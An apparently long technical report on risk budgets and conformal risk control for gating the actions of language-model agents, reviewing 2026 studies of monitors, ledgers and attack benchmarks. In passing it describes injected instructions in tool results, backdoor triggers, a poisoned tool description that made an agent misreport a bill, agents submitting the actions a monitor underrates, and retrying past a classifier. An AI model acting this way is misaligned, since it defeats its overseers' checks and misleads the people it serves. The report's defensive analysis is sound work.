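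*NEXUS* (2026) goes further and converts its score into a probability. It uses nine features of an agent's plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. However, the benchmark consists of 428 synthetic cases, and the share of unsafe plans among them may not resemble the share in a company's own systems.

### Counting failures in past runs

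Past runs provide the most direct estimate, if there are enough of them. Suppose an action fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below p, the operator needs a clean record so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the risk were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

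The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| What the operator wants to confirm | Risk | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget for a whole episode | 1% | 300 |
| Charge for the migration | 0.5% | 600 |
| Charge for a message | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Charge for the migration with a tested backup | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Step allowance under an even split | 0.0033% | 90,000 |
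| Charge for a reversible edit | 0.001% | 300,000 |

The smallest charges need the most evidence. No number of trials can confirm a charge of zero, so the company has to justify charging zero for file reads by making harm impossible, for instance with read-only access. The roughly 60 cases that *NEXUS* set aside to fit its probabilities are too few to confirm a risk below about 5%.

These numbers are also minimums. If an action's true risk is half the limit, the chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure is only 22%. For a 95% chance of passing, its true risk must be at most about 1/58 of the limit. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p. If the company certifies ten types of action with 95% confidence each, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten limits are right. Reaching 95% confidence for all ten together takes about 5.3/p trials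 per type.

Splitting the budget among more steps makes the risk estimates harder to verify. If a budget of δ is split evenly among N steps, each step may use δ/N, so the operator needs 3N/δ clean trials for every type of action, and doubling the length of the episode doubles that number. By contrast, 300 clean episodes would be enough to confirm that the episode's total risk is below 1%, which is one reason to calibrate entire runs instead.

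Pooling the trials of similar actions gives a lower upper limit on their average risk, but not on the risk of the worst kind. If the agent has 90 kinds of database command and the company has 1,000 clean trials of each, the 90,000 pooled trials show that the average risk is below 0.0033%. One kind could still carry a risk of 0.3% if the other 89 carried none, and 0.3% is the same limit that its own 1,000 trials support. Pooling is sound if the commands are alike, or if the agent will keep using them in the same proportions as in the trials.

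The trials must also be independent and current. A thousand deletions in one run share any mistake about which database is live, so they count as little more than one trial. A company that runs ten migrations a day needs two months to collect 600, and by then it may have replaced the model. Khosravi and Huo point out that when a model keeps learning after deployment, a test calibrated on an earlier version doesn't carry over to the updated one.

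Published harm rates are also difficult to use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures help compare the two modes, but they can't be converted into a risk per action because they exclude unflagged sessions.

### Fixed values by type of action

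An operator who lacks data can assign a fixed charge to each type of action. Anthropic's permission system already works somewhat like this. It always allows file reads, lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because version control can usually reverse them, and sends almost everything else to the classifier. The first two groups in effect have a charge of zero. According to Machine Heart, many of the risky changes in the independent test got through as project edits. A reversible edit can have an irreversible effect, for example if a deployment system automatically applies a changed settings file.

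An agent can't lower fixed risk values with a persuasive explanation. The main difficulty is deciding how to group actions into classes that share a value. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, and notes that coarse classes block safe actions while fine ones become a burden to maintain. Each fine class also has fewer past trials to estimate risk from.

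Language models might help set the initial values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. The panels' calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, far lower than that of the agents' forecasts about their own patches. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent outperformed every agent in the reference data. An operator could use such a panel to distinguish a 5% risk from a 30% risk, but it is far too coarse to distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%. Reference data are also thinnest for rare disasters.

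### Why a good average fails after selection

An estimator that is right on average can still be wrong about the actions that reach the gate. In Wang's earlier example, the monitor estimates every candidate's risk as r, but half are harmless and half carry a risk of 2r. If r is 0.1%, a 1% budget covers ten actions. If all ten come from the dangerous half, each carries a risk of 0.2%, and the episode's risk is about 2%.

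The factor of two comes from the even division between safe and dangerous candidates. If one candidate in 100 carries all the risk and the agent submits only the dangerous ones, the charges are 100 times too low. Wang adds that a system of agents can repeat the selection at every level. If three layers each pass on the more dangerous half of what they receive, the error can reach a factor of eight.

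An agent can produce this pattern without bad intent. It may do the routine work in a sandbox and turn to the gate only for changes it couldn't test there. Those changes are the most likely to go wrong, so an average over all changes understates their risk.

The monitor's random errors can have the same effect. Suppose an agent prepares ten versions of a command, each with a 0.1% risk, and the monitor rates each version at either 0.05% or 0.15% with equal probability. The ratings are correct on average, but if the agent submits the version with the lowest rating, the gate will almost always deduct 0.05% from the budget, half the true risk.

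Retries raise a similar concern. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. It has to stop after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If each of three attempts at the same dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to give similar attempts the same result and the agent has instructions to look for a safer approach.

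### When the surroundings change

Li also tested the first stage of the traffic analysis on unfamiliar data. Six models each sorted traffic from a different dataset while keeping the confidence threshold set on their original one. Li tested transfer in two directions, with 2,000 cases for each of the twelve combinations of model and direction. The output omitted the true category in every case.

Two of the models still ranked the correct category first in 77% to 78% of cases in one direction. But they had been nearly certain of their answers on familiar traffic, so the thresholds were very strict, and their confidence on the new traffic never reached those thresholds. One model needed 98.8% confidence in a category to include it, and its confidence in the true category never exceeded 86.6%. A ledger that kept deducting the original error rate would have been wrong at every step, even though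 some of the models looked acceptable on an ordinary accuracy test.

The failure in this experiment was easy to notice because the classifiers returned no category for at least 96% of the traffic. That should rarely happen under normal conditions, and an operator can see it without knowing the right answers. A risk monitor's failure may be harder to notice, because the ledger shows nothing unusual if the monitor rates unfamiliar dangerous actions as safe. When *DreamGuard* moved to AgentDojo, its misses rose along with its false alarms. A sudden increase in alarms is therefore a reason to recheck the charges, but a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the charges are right.

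### What an operator can do about wrong estimates

One response is to charge a conservative upper limit instead of the best guess. After 600 clean migrations, the charge would be 0.5%. After only 60, it would be 5%, and the gate would refuse the migration. New types of action would be nearly impossible at first. This is reasonable for a live database, but the company would have to gather its evidence on test copies or under human supervision. The caution also accumulates when limits are added together. Li's separate upper limits for the two stages added up to 10.6%, two points more than the limit from the direct count. And an upper limit protects only against chance variation in the data, so 600 clean but easy migrations don't establish a limit on the risk of a difficult one.

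Calibrating each class of action separately addresses part of the selection problem. If migrations with a tested backup have their own charge, an agent that mostly submits migrations without one can't benefit from the better record of backed-up migrations. Selection can still occur within a class when the agent knows something the classes ignore, such as the size of the table. An operator can't remove the problem by making the classes finer and finer, because each split leaves less evidence for each part.

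A more direct approach is to audit the system as deployed and count violations only among approved actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful, and the gate approves 1,000, including 150 of the harmful ones. The average risk is 2% across all proposals but 15% among approved actions, so the ledger should use 15%.

Two recent methods control errors of this kind for language-model outputs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an AI judge withhold a verdict when it is uncertain. The method uses cases labelled by people to set the threshold for withholding, so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts given stays below a chosen limit. It assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

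Khosravi and Huo's method can handle a model that changes during use. In their main example, a hospital wants no more than 5% of the answers it releases to fail an automatic check. The method tracks the evidence for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the most permissive one with enough support. The number of checked answers it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, which is manageable for a 5% limit but not for a 0.005% limit. The method also needs a verdict on every released answer, but a company may not discover lost records for weeks.

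Auditing leaves another gap because the company doesn't see what a blocked action would have done. When an approved action causes harm, the company can learn that the action's risk estimate was too low. It learns much less about estimates that are too high, unless it tests some of the blocked actions on a copy of the system.

The last option is to give up the guarantee and use the estimates only to decide which actions to review. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the order is still correct, and the gate will still send the migration to a human before the edits. But errors are rarely that uniform. In the worked episode, the migration has an estimated risk of 0.5% and each message 0.1%. If only the message estimate is ten times too low, a message is twice as risky as the migration, and the reviewer is checking the less risky action.

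Nevertheless, many companies today can justify no more than a ranking of their rare, dangerous actions by risk. An operator who uses the estimates this way should treat the budget as a limit on a score. The total of 0.836% may then help compare two plans, but it doesn't justify telling customers that fewer than one episode in 100 will lose their records.

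## Can whole runs be calibrated instead of dividing a budget?

A limit on a score means little until someone checks how runs with that score turned out. A company with records of complete runs can give each past run one score, note whether it contained a violation, and use the results to set a single threshold for future runs. Each run counts as one data point. The steps inside it can depend on each other in any way, because nobody adds or multiplies their probabilities.

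### Conformal risk control

The method for setting such a threshold comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that the past runs and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The next run must not differ systematically from the past ones, but the runs don't have to be independent.

Suppose a higher score means a riskier run, and the gate accepts a run if its score is at most λ. For each of n past runs, let Rᵢ(λ) be 1 if the gate would have accepted the run and the run contained a violation, and 0 otherwise. The company picks the largest λ that satisfies:

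(1 + R₁(λ) + … + Rₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of an accepted failure, so it plays the part of the risk budget δ. The proof compares λ with a threshold that the company could only set with hindsight:

1. Suppose the company also knew how the next run will end. It could then choose the largest threshold at which accepted failures make up at most α of all n + 1 runs.
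2. The next run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being an accepted failure at that threshold is at most α.
3. The company doesn't know the outcome, so the formula counts the next run as a failure in advance. That is the extra 1. The company's threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one set with hindsight.
4. A stricter threshold accepts fewer runs, so it can't add accepted failures.

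With 999 past runs and a 1% target, the formula allows nine accepted failures. If 40 of the runs contained a violation, the company sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score among those 40. The gate then stops 31 of them, along with every harmless run that scores above the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the gate would then stop about 78% of all runs.

The method leaves little of the risk budget unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk also has a lower limit, 0.8% in this example, if the runs are independent, no scores are tied, and the risk would exceed the target without a gate.

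Step 4 of the proof can fail for an agent, because a stricter threshold might stop a migration halfway and leave the table in a worse state than if the agent had finished. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the risk can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each run the worst loss it would have at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the proof really depends on stability, which roughly means that no single run has much influence on the result.

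The guarantee covers whatever the company treats as a data point. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to single actions of an agent that operates a phone, so a 1% target limits the average rate of harmful actions, not the risk of harm over a whole run. Single actions also fit the exchangeability assumption poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each action changes what the agent will face next, so calibrating every step separately gives no guarantee for the run.

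### Scoring a run by its worst step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced whole-run calibration to language-model planning with a robot system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps and gives its confidence in each, and the robot keeps the options above a confidence threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

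To set the threshold for tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each practice task by the model's *lowest* confidence in a correct option at any step. The lowest confidence is above the threshold exactly when the confidence at every step is, so the robot can apply the threshold one step at a time, without knowing what comes later. The guarantee still covers the whole task, without dividing a risk budget among the steps.

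In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same construction to software pipelines, using the highest uncertainty across the stages instead of the lowest confidence. (KnowNo's multi-step version has a joint guarantee, though Kotte writes that KnowNo lacks one.) The test pipeline finds names in a text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. With 1,000 calibration sentences, 500 test sentences and a 90% target, all three stages stayed within the threshold for 96.4% of sentences. An even split under the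 union bound achieved 93.4%, and calibrating each stage at 90% without correction achieved 86.5%.

We can learn little about mistakes from these figures because Kotte computed the scores from the pipeline's own predictions, not from the correct answers. The 96.4% is the share of sentences on which the pipeline was confident enough. With an 80% target, the method reached only 76.6%, apparently because the calibration and test sentences were not exchangeable, although both were news sentences from the same collection. In a check on the first stage with a 95% target, the stage reached 90.6% on the original split, but averaged 95.0% when Kotte shuffled the two sets together and split them again.

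### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to agents that look up documents, call tools and then answer. Each step gets a score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, for instance from a check on whether the document supports the answer or from a tool's error message. The score of the run is:

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

Although this looks like the product formula for independent steps, the guarantee doesn't require independence, because S only has to rank the runs. People or automatic checks label each past run as failed or not, and the formula above sets the threshold.

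The product combines small risks that the worst-step score leaves out, but in long runs it can mostly reflect the number of steps. If each of 300 steps scores 0.05, the run's score is above 0.999999. A ten-step run with one step at 0.99 and nine at 0.05 scores only 0.994, so it ranks as safer. The worst-step score reverses that order. Either score gives a valid guarantee, but a poor choice makes the gate stop many harmless runs.

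Opoku and Banahene tested the method with a target of 8%. Partway through each test, they made retrieval less reliable, and in most tests they did the same to tool use. They compared a threshold on the final answer's score, a fixed threshold on the whole run's score, and their full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. The table shows accepted failures after the change, as a share of all runs.

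| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval for public reading questions | 31.7% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live loop of retrieval, tool and answer | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Scoring only the final answer missed failures earlier in the run, such as relying on the wrong document for an answer that sounds right. Scoring the whole run solved this in four of the five tests. But in the live loop, the fixed threshold let through almost three times the permitted failures, because the new runs no longer resembled the old ones.

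The full method met the target there by stopping 86.4% of the tasks. The 5.5% is a share of all tasks, and the agent answered only 13.6% of them, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed somewhere. A risk budget also counts violations over all episodes, so the method limits the right quantity for a budget. But a customer whose run goes ahead may face a much higher risk than the target suggests. Khosravi and Huo's method instead limits the error rate among released answers.

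Opoku and Banahene also derive a bound for changed conditions, which adds a margin for the difference between old and new runs. In an audit, the median margin after the change was 67.5 percentage points, on top of an 8% target, so the bound guaranteed almost nothing. The agents in all these tests were simulations or scripts without a language model, and their runs had only a few steps.

### Stopping a run before the harm

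ToolChain-CRC counts a stopped run as harmless. That is right for an answer, which the system can withhold, but stopping a run after the agent has deleted the records doesn't restore them. For an agent that can do this, the company should count a violation as accepted unless the gate would have stopped the run before that step. If stopping does no harm itself, a stricter threshold still can't add accepted failures, so the guarantee still holds. The product score can't fall during a run, so the gate can compare it with the threshold before every step.

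When the gate stops the agent, it must also end the run or hand it to a person. If the agent is instead told why it was stopped and tries another route, the calibration data may not include runs of that kind.

ToolChain-CRC also includes a separate alarm that operates during the run. It tracks a number that starts at 1, grows when the measured risk is above the target and shrinks when the risk is below it. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm goes off when the number reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that an acceptable run reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The proof doesn't limit how many dangerous runs the alarm misses, and because evidence builds up gradually, the alarm may go off too late to stop a single catastrophic command.

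*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar alarm to stop coding agents that are likely to fail, and derives conditions under which the alarm also catches failing runs with high probability. The alarm uses simple rules learned from complete past runs, such as checking whether the agent repeats an action and the tool call then fails. On real software problems with a small model, it reduced token use by 34%, and 21.6% of the runs it let finish were correct, compared with 18.3% without it. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These figures imply that it caught only about 30% of the failing runs, which would be far too few for a safety gate.

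### Dividing a budget and then certifying the result

A budget can also be divided among parts of a system and tested on complete runs. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a cascade, in which a cheap model answers a question if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model. At most one model's answer is accepted, so the probabilities of accepting a wrong answer at each stage add up exactly to the total, which the union bound usually overestimates.

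The method divides the total budget α into shares αₖ and fixes all thresholds. It then runs the complete cascade on fresh questions and counts the wrong answers accepted at each stage. With mₖ wrong answers in nₖ questions, stage k passes if:

(mₖ + 1) / (nₖ + 1) ≤ αₖ

If any stage fails, the operator uses a fallback chosen in advance. Fallback answers count as zero risk even when they are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. This hardly mattered in the main tests, because at most 1% of questions needed a fallback.

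The budget in those tests was 45%, far looser than a safety limit. Three language models answered general-knowledge, mathematics and common-sense questions. Compared with an even split, giving cheaper models more of the budget reduced computing cost by 13% to 33% but raised the rate of wrong accepted answers by 1.3 to 3 percentage points, a trade-off that robot planners also face. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three sets of questions.

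Dividing the budget shows which stage is at fault, but it can also block a system that is safe enough overall. With a 25% budget for the mathematics questions, the corrected error rates added up to 18.2%, but the cascade still failed because the last stage had one more wrong answer than its share allowed.

The same exact addition works for an agent if the company sorts failed runs by their *first* violation, since each run has at most one. Suppose the company divides a 1% budget into 0.5% for migrations, 0.3% for messages and 0.2% for edits, and tests the agent on 3,000 runs. The formula allows 14, 8 and 5 first violations respectively, or 27 in total, compared with 29 for an undivided budget. Dividing the budget lowers the total allowed by only two, and the company learns which kind of action needs improvement.

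### How many runs does it take?

Even with no accepted failures, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest target that n runs can support. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. In the worked episode, a migration with a tested backup has a 0.05% risk, and a target that low would need at least 1,999 runs.

These numbers are about a third of those for a clean record with 95% confidence, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the next run. Suppose a company deploys an agent only if 99 test runs are clean, and the agent's true risk is 2%. The agent passes the test 13.5% of the time. If we count the risk as zero when it fails and isn't deployed, the average risk is 0.135 × 2% = 0.27%, well within the 1% target, but customers still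 face a risk of 2% whenever the agent passes.

Ren and colleagues avoid this by tightening the threshold until the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. For a failure limit of 25%, they used 400 practice scenarios, which took about four hours to label. This kind of guarantee is more useful to a company with one deployment than an average over many deployments. Khosravi and Huo aim for a stronger bound that holds at every moment of a single deployment.

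More calibration runs don't help if they come from a different agent or mix of tasks than the one deployed. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends recalibrating after an update, and doesn't cover attackers who choose their requests after seeing the calibration data. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that exploits agents' tendency to go along with their peers, which calibration on clean data doesn't account for. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gets more out of the same data, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still assumes that calibration and deployment runs are exchangeable.

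### Rare catastrophes disappear in the average

If one run in 50 includes a migration, half of the migrations could destroy the database without exceeding a 1% limit on failures across all runs, provided nothing else went wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for the fields of a tool call, such as the text of an email and its recipient. About 12% of the fields determined where an action goes, so a 1% limit across all fields could allow hidden instructions to corrupt about 8% of that group.

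Rahman and colleagues address this averaging by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field. This worked for destinations, which had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model. Fields with passwords or other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, and the smallest limit the data could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pool such rare fields with others, which brings back some of the averaging.

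The company would have the same difficulty with migrations. Certifying them separately at 0.1% takes 999 runs that contain a migration, or about 50,000 runs in all. The company also needs examples of disasters to learn which scores precede them. It would have to produce those examples on test copies, and runs on the copies may not be exchangeable with runs on the live system.

### Choosing between the two, or combining them

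| | Budget divided among steps | Threshold calibrated on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A sound risk estimate for every type of action | Labelled complete runs, at least 99 for a 1% target |
| Guarantee | Limits the episode's risk if every charge is high enough | Limits the average risk over runs like the past ones |
| Steps that fail together | Can make the limit far too strict | No effect on the guarantee |
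| Use during the run | Can save budget for a valuable action | Stops the run at the threshold, whatever the next step is worth |
| Rare catastrophes | Can have their own budget and safeguards | Need many runs that contain the dangerous action |

For an agent that does thousands of similar short jobs, calibrating whole runs is better because there is plenty of data and the company doesn't have to estimate the risk of each step. Dividing a budget suits long, varied jobs in which a few actions carry most of the risk. A single threshold can't make the gate refuse the deletion of old logs so that the migration can go ahead later.

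A company can also use the ledger's total as a run's score. It recomputes the ledger for 999 past runs and notes the total at the moment each violation got through. For a 1% target, it sets the limit just below the tenth lowest of these totals, which might put the limit at 0.12%. If all the charges are ten times too low, the limit comes out ten times lower as well, so the error does no damage. The gate can still reserve part of the limit for later actions, as long as the company applied the same rules when it replayed the past runs. If the agent learns to favour actions that the ledger undercharges, the company has to calibrate again.

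This ties the budget for common harms to test results, but it can't do the same for the loss of the database. The company still needs a separate catastrophe budget for that loss, supported by tested backups and narrow access rights.

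## What have tests of budgets for language-model agents found?

In 2026, researchers published at least five tests of running budgets for language-model agents. The tests used benchmarks, recorded runs, simulations and test databases, so none measured how often deployed agents cause harm. Only one used a probability of harm per episode as its budget.

In their test, Yu and colleagues limit the share of episodes with a harmful event. Pan and colleagues limit a severity score. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits how much an agent does. *The Irreversibility Budget* and *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) both limit financial losses.

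| Test | What the budget limits | What a step uses up | What happens when too little is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Share of episodes with harm | Nothing; the gate compares a score with a calibrated threshold | The gate ends the run and hands it over |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 severity points per run | The points scored by the step's result | The agent tries another action, then the run ends |
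| Du and colleagues | Tool calls, writing calls and tokens | One call, or the tokens used | The agent has to reconsider, and the limit rises by half |
| *The Irreversibility Budget* | Losses of a whole fleet in a period | A cautious estimate of the loss after recovery | The gate refuses or asks an approver |
| Chen | Losses within one task | A cautious estimate of the loss compared with a safe alternative | The gate substitutes the safe alternative or asks a human |

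### A threshold set on recorded episodes

Yu and colleagues apply conformal risk control to whole runs. Their gate scores each proposed action and ends the run before the first one that scores above a threshold. They randomly split their recorded AgentDojo runs in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of test runs in which harm occurred before the stop stayed within the budget.

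The gate stopped almost every episode at strict budgets. Its score is a weighted sum of simple features, such as whether the history contains private data, and private records raise the score even when they are unrelated to the proposed action. Showing the scorer only the records connected to the action roughly halved its input at intermediate budgets and let the agent finish more tasks. But a random selection of the same size worked about as well, so most of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from showing the scorer fewer records. The choice of records did matter in artificial examples where harmful and harmless branches of work ran side by side.

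The result can't be read as a harm rate for ordinary use, because AgentDojo's designers chose how often attacks occur and an unaudited automatic procedure classified episodes as harmful or not. Old runs also can't be used to calibrate the gates by Pan and colleagues and Du and colleagues, because those gates tell the agent to try again. An operator would need new runs with the gate switched on.

### A budget of severity points

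In Pan and colleagues' system, a run starts with 20 points. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible results of the proposed action, scores them, and averages roughly the worst 5%, with somewhat more weight on the worst of these. If that average exceeds the remaining points, the system rejects the action and the agent chooses another. After about three failed attempts, the run ends with a fixed safe reply.

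When the system approves an action, it deducts the score of the actual result, whereas Wang's gate deducts the full risk even if the action turns out well. Suppose an action's worst results average 15 points, but its usual result is one point. An agent that is lucky each time could take this action six times before the points run out. The budget therefore limits how bad the next step may be, given what has already gone wrong, but it doesn't add up the risks the agent has taken.

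The scores come from rules and a language model's rating. The rules use words in the tool's name and arguments to sort each call into one of four levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points. They multiply those points by up to 2.2 depending on the kind of operation, and by further factors for outside recipients and personal data. Under the rules alone, reading a file scores 0.4 points, so 50 reads would use up the budget, and the software agent's 260 reads would total 104 points. A call to a tool named "send_email" would score at least 21.6 points, more than the budget, because the name contains two of the warning words. The language model's rating can change these figures, but a budget on this scale suits the short runs of a benchmark better than a 300-step job.

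The budget reduced successful attacks in every test where they were common. On Agent Security Bench, the figures are averages over four models.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, instructions added to the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, instructions in tool results | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Agent Security Bench, hidden backdoor trigger | 85.2% | 35.2% |
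| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

Without an attack, the agents completed about as many Agent Security Bench tasks as before (63.6%, compared with 61.8%). Computing time rose by a factor of 2.34, mostly because of the sampling. Pan and colleagues chose a budget of 20 points after trying budgets from 5 to 10,000 against the first kind of attack in the table, so the result for that attack may be somewhat too favorable.

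They also report a false positive rate of 36.68% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which they describe as the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as risky. That figure is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks completed. By the same measure, an agent with no guard has a false positive rate of 43.26%, even though it can't flag anything. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the budget blocks harmless steps.

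To find out which parts matter, Pan and colleagues removed them one at a time. Averaged over the same four models, the attacks then succeeded this often:

| Version | Instructions in the request | Instructions in tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Without modelling how risk carries over between steps | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| Without extra weight on the worst results | 62.5% | 38.7% |
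| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary average instead of the worst results | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No budget check | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Removing the budget hurt results most, but this doesn't show that a budget *shared* between steps works better than a separate limit on each one. Removing it seems to leave no check at all, because the attack rates for Llama 3 70B, one of the models, are then identical to those with no defence. A fairer test would replace the shared budget with a fixed limit per step. The comparison with the ordinary average has a similar problem. An average over all results is lower than an average over the worst ones, so the same 20-point budget would permit more, and a smaller budget might have narrowed the gap.

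Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong scores by changing 10% of the scores at random. Attack success rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, while task completion fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors largely cancel out over 200 samples, but a scorer that consistently underrates one type of action would make the same mistake in every sample.

### A budget on activity

Du and colleagues observe that permitted actions can add up to harm. In their example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Because the agent is allowed to restart the service, a check on single actions approves each restart, and the service stays down.

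Their system combines two kinds of rules. Some come from the user's request, such as "send only to this address" or "at most two messages", and the system blocks any call that breaks one of them. The others come from past runs on similar tasks. They include a list of the tools those runs used, which is also binding, and limits on total tool calls, on calls that write data or contact someone outside, and on tokens. Each limit is set at the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 should exceed it.

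When a run exceeds a limit, the system holds the call and asks the agent to reread the user's request and decide whether the action is necessary. It then raises the limit by half and lets the run continue. If the limit on writing calls starts at 10, the first intervention raises it to 15, the second to 22.5, and the ninth to 384, so an agent that keeps going could make 300 writing calls with nine reminders. Because the limits don't cap the total number of calls, they can't be used to derive a bound on harm.

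On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 kinds of work such as finance, medicine and customer service, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent completed slightly more tasks under attack than before (69.1%, compared with 65.7%) and about as many as before when there was no attack. The share of attacks that still succeeded ranged from 0% in macOS tasks to 39.4% in medical tasks. On AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn (a benchmark of open-ended tasks), the share fell from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%.

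Most of this improvement came from other rules than the activity limits. Du and colleagues switched the rules on one group at a time:

| Rules in force | Attack success, DTap telecom tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Request's rules for single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus the request's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
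| Plus the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus activity limits from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

In the telecom tasks, the activity limits prevented no further attacks. On AgentDyn they prevented some, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Limits based on the totals stated in the user's request prevented more attacks there, cutting attack success from 22.4% to 9.1%. Such a total is also a small budget, and it works well because the user has said how many emails or how much money the job should take.

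Activity is also only a rough measure of danger. The call that deleted PocketOS's database would have added just one to the count, the same as a harmless call. When Du and colleagues let an attacker refine its instructions over as many as 200 attempts per task, up to 15.7% of the attacks on telecom tasks succeeded, all by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. In one case, the altered description contained an instruction to round bills up. The agent looked up the right account, found a bill of $75.89 and reported $80, without making any unusual calls. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

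The same system also prevented some harm that no attacker had caused. In 12 tasks, the web page that the agent needed returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in ten of them, mostly probing other addresses that the user hadn't asked for. With the rules in force, it did so in none, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Du and colleagues credit the activity limits, but they don't report this test with only those limits removed.

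An operator needs representative past runs to set such limits. When Du and colleagues instead used requests invented by a language model, attacks succeeded about as often, but on Agent Security Bench the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 80% to 48%.

### One account for a whole fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* simulates 50 purchasing agents that work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company accepts losses of up to $250,000 over the simulated period. On average, it can recover three quarters of an order's price by returning or reselling the goods.

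The agents rarely buy anything except during a supplier's price alert, which lasts for 50 of the 1,000 time steps and makes every agent a hundred times as likely to buy. The agents are expected to propose about 125 orders during the alert and 24 in the other 950 steps.

With limits on single orders only, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared ledger, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, so the true rate of overruns is probably below 1.3%. The ledger charges 52% of each order's price, which covers the loss in 95% of cases, and refuses any order that would bring the total above $250,000.

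The factor grew to 9.7 with 200 agents and to 48 with 1,000. It is almost exactly proportional to the number of agents, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the company's tolerance and the agents' individual limits fixed. With ten agents, the individual limits were enough. The factor of 48 therefore applies to a company that adds agents without revising its limits.

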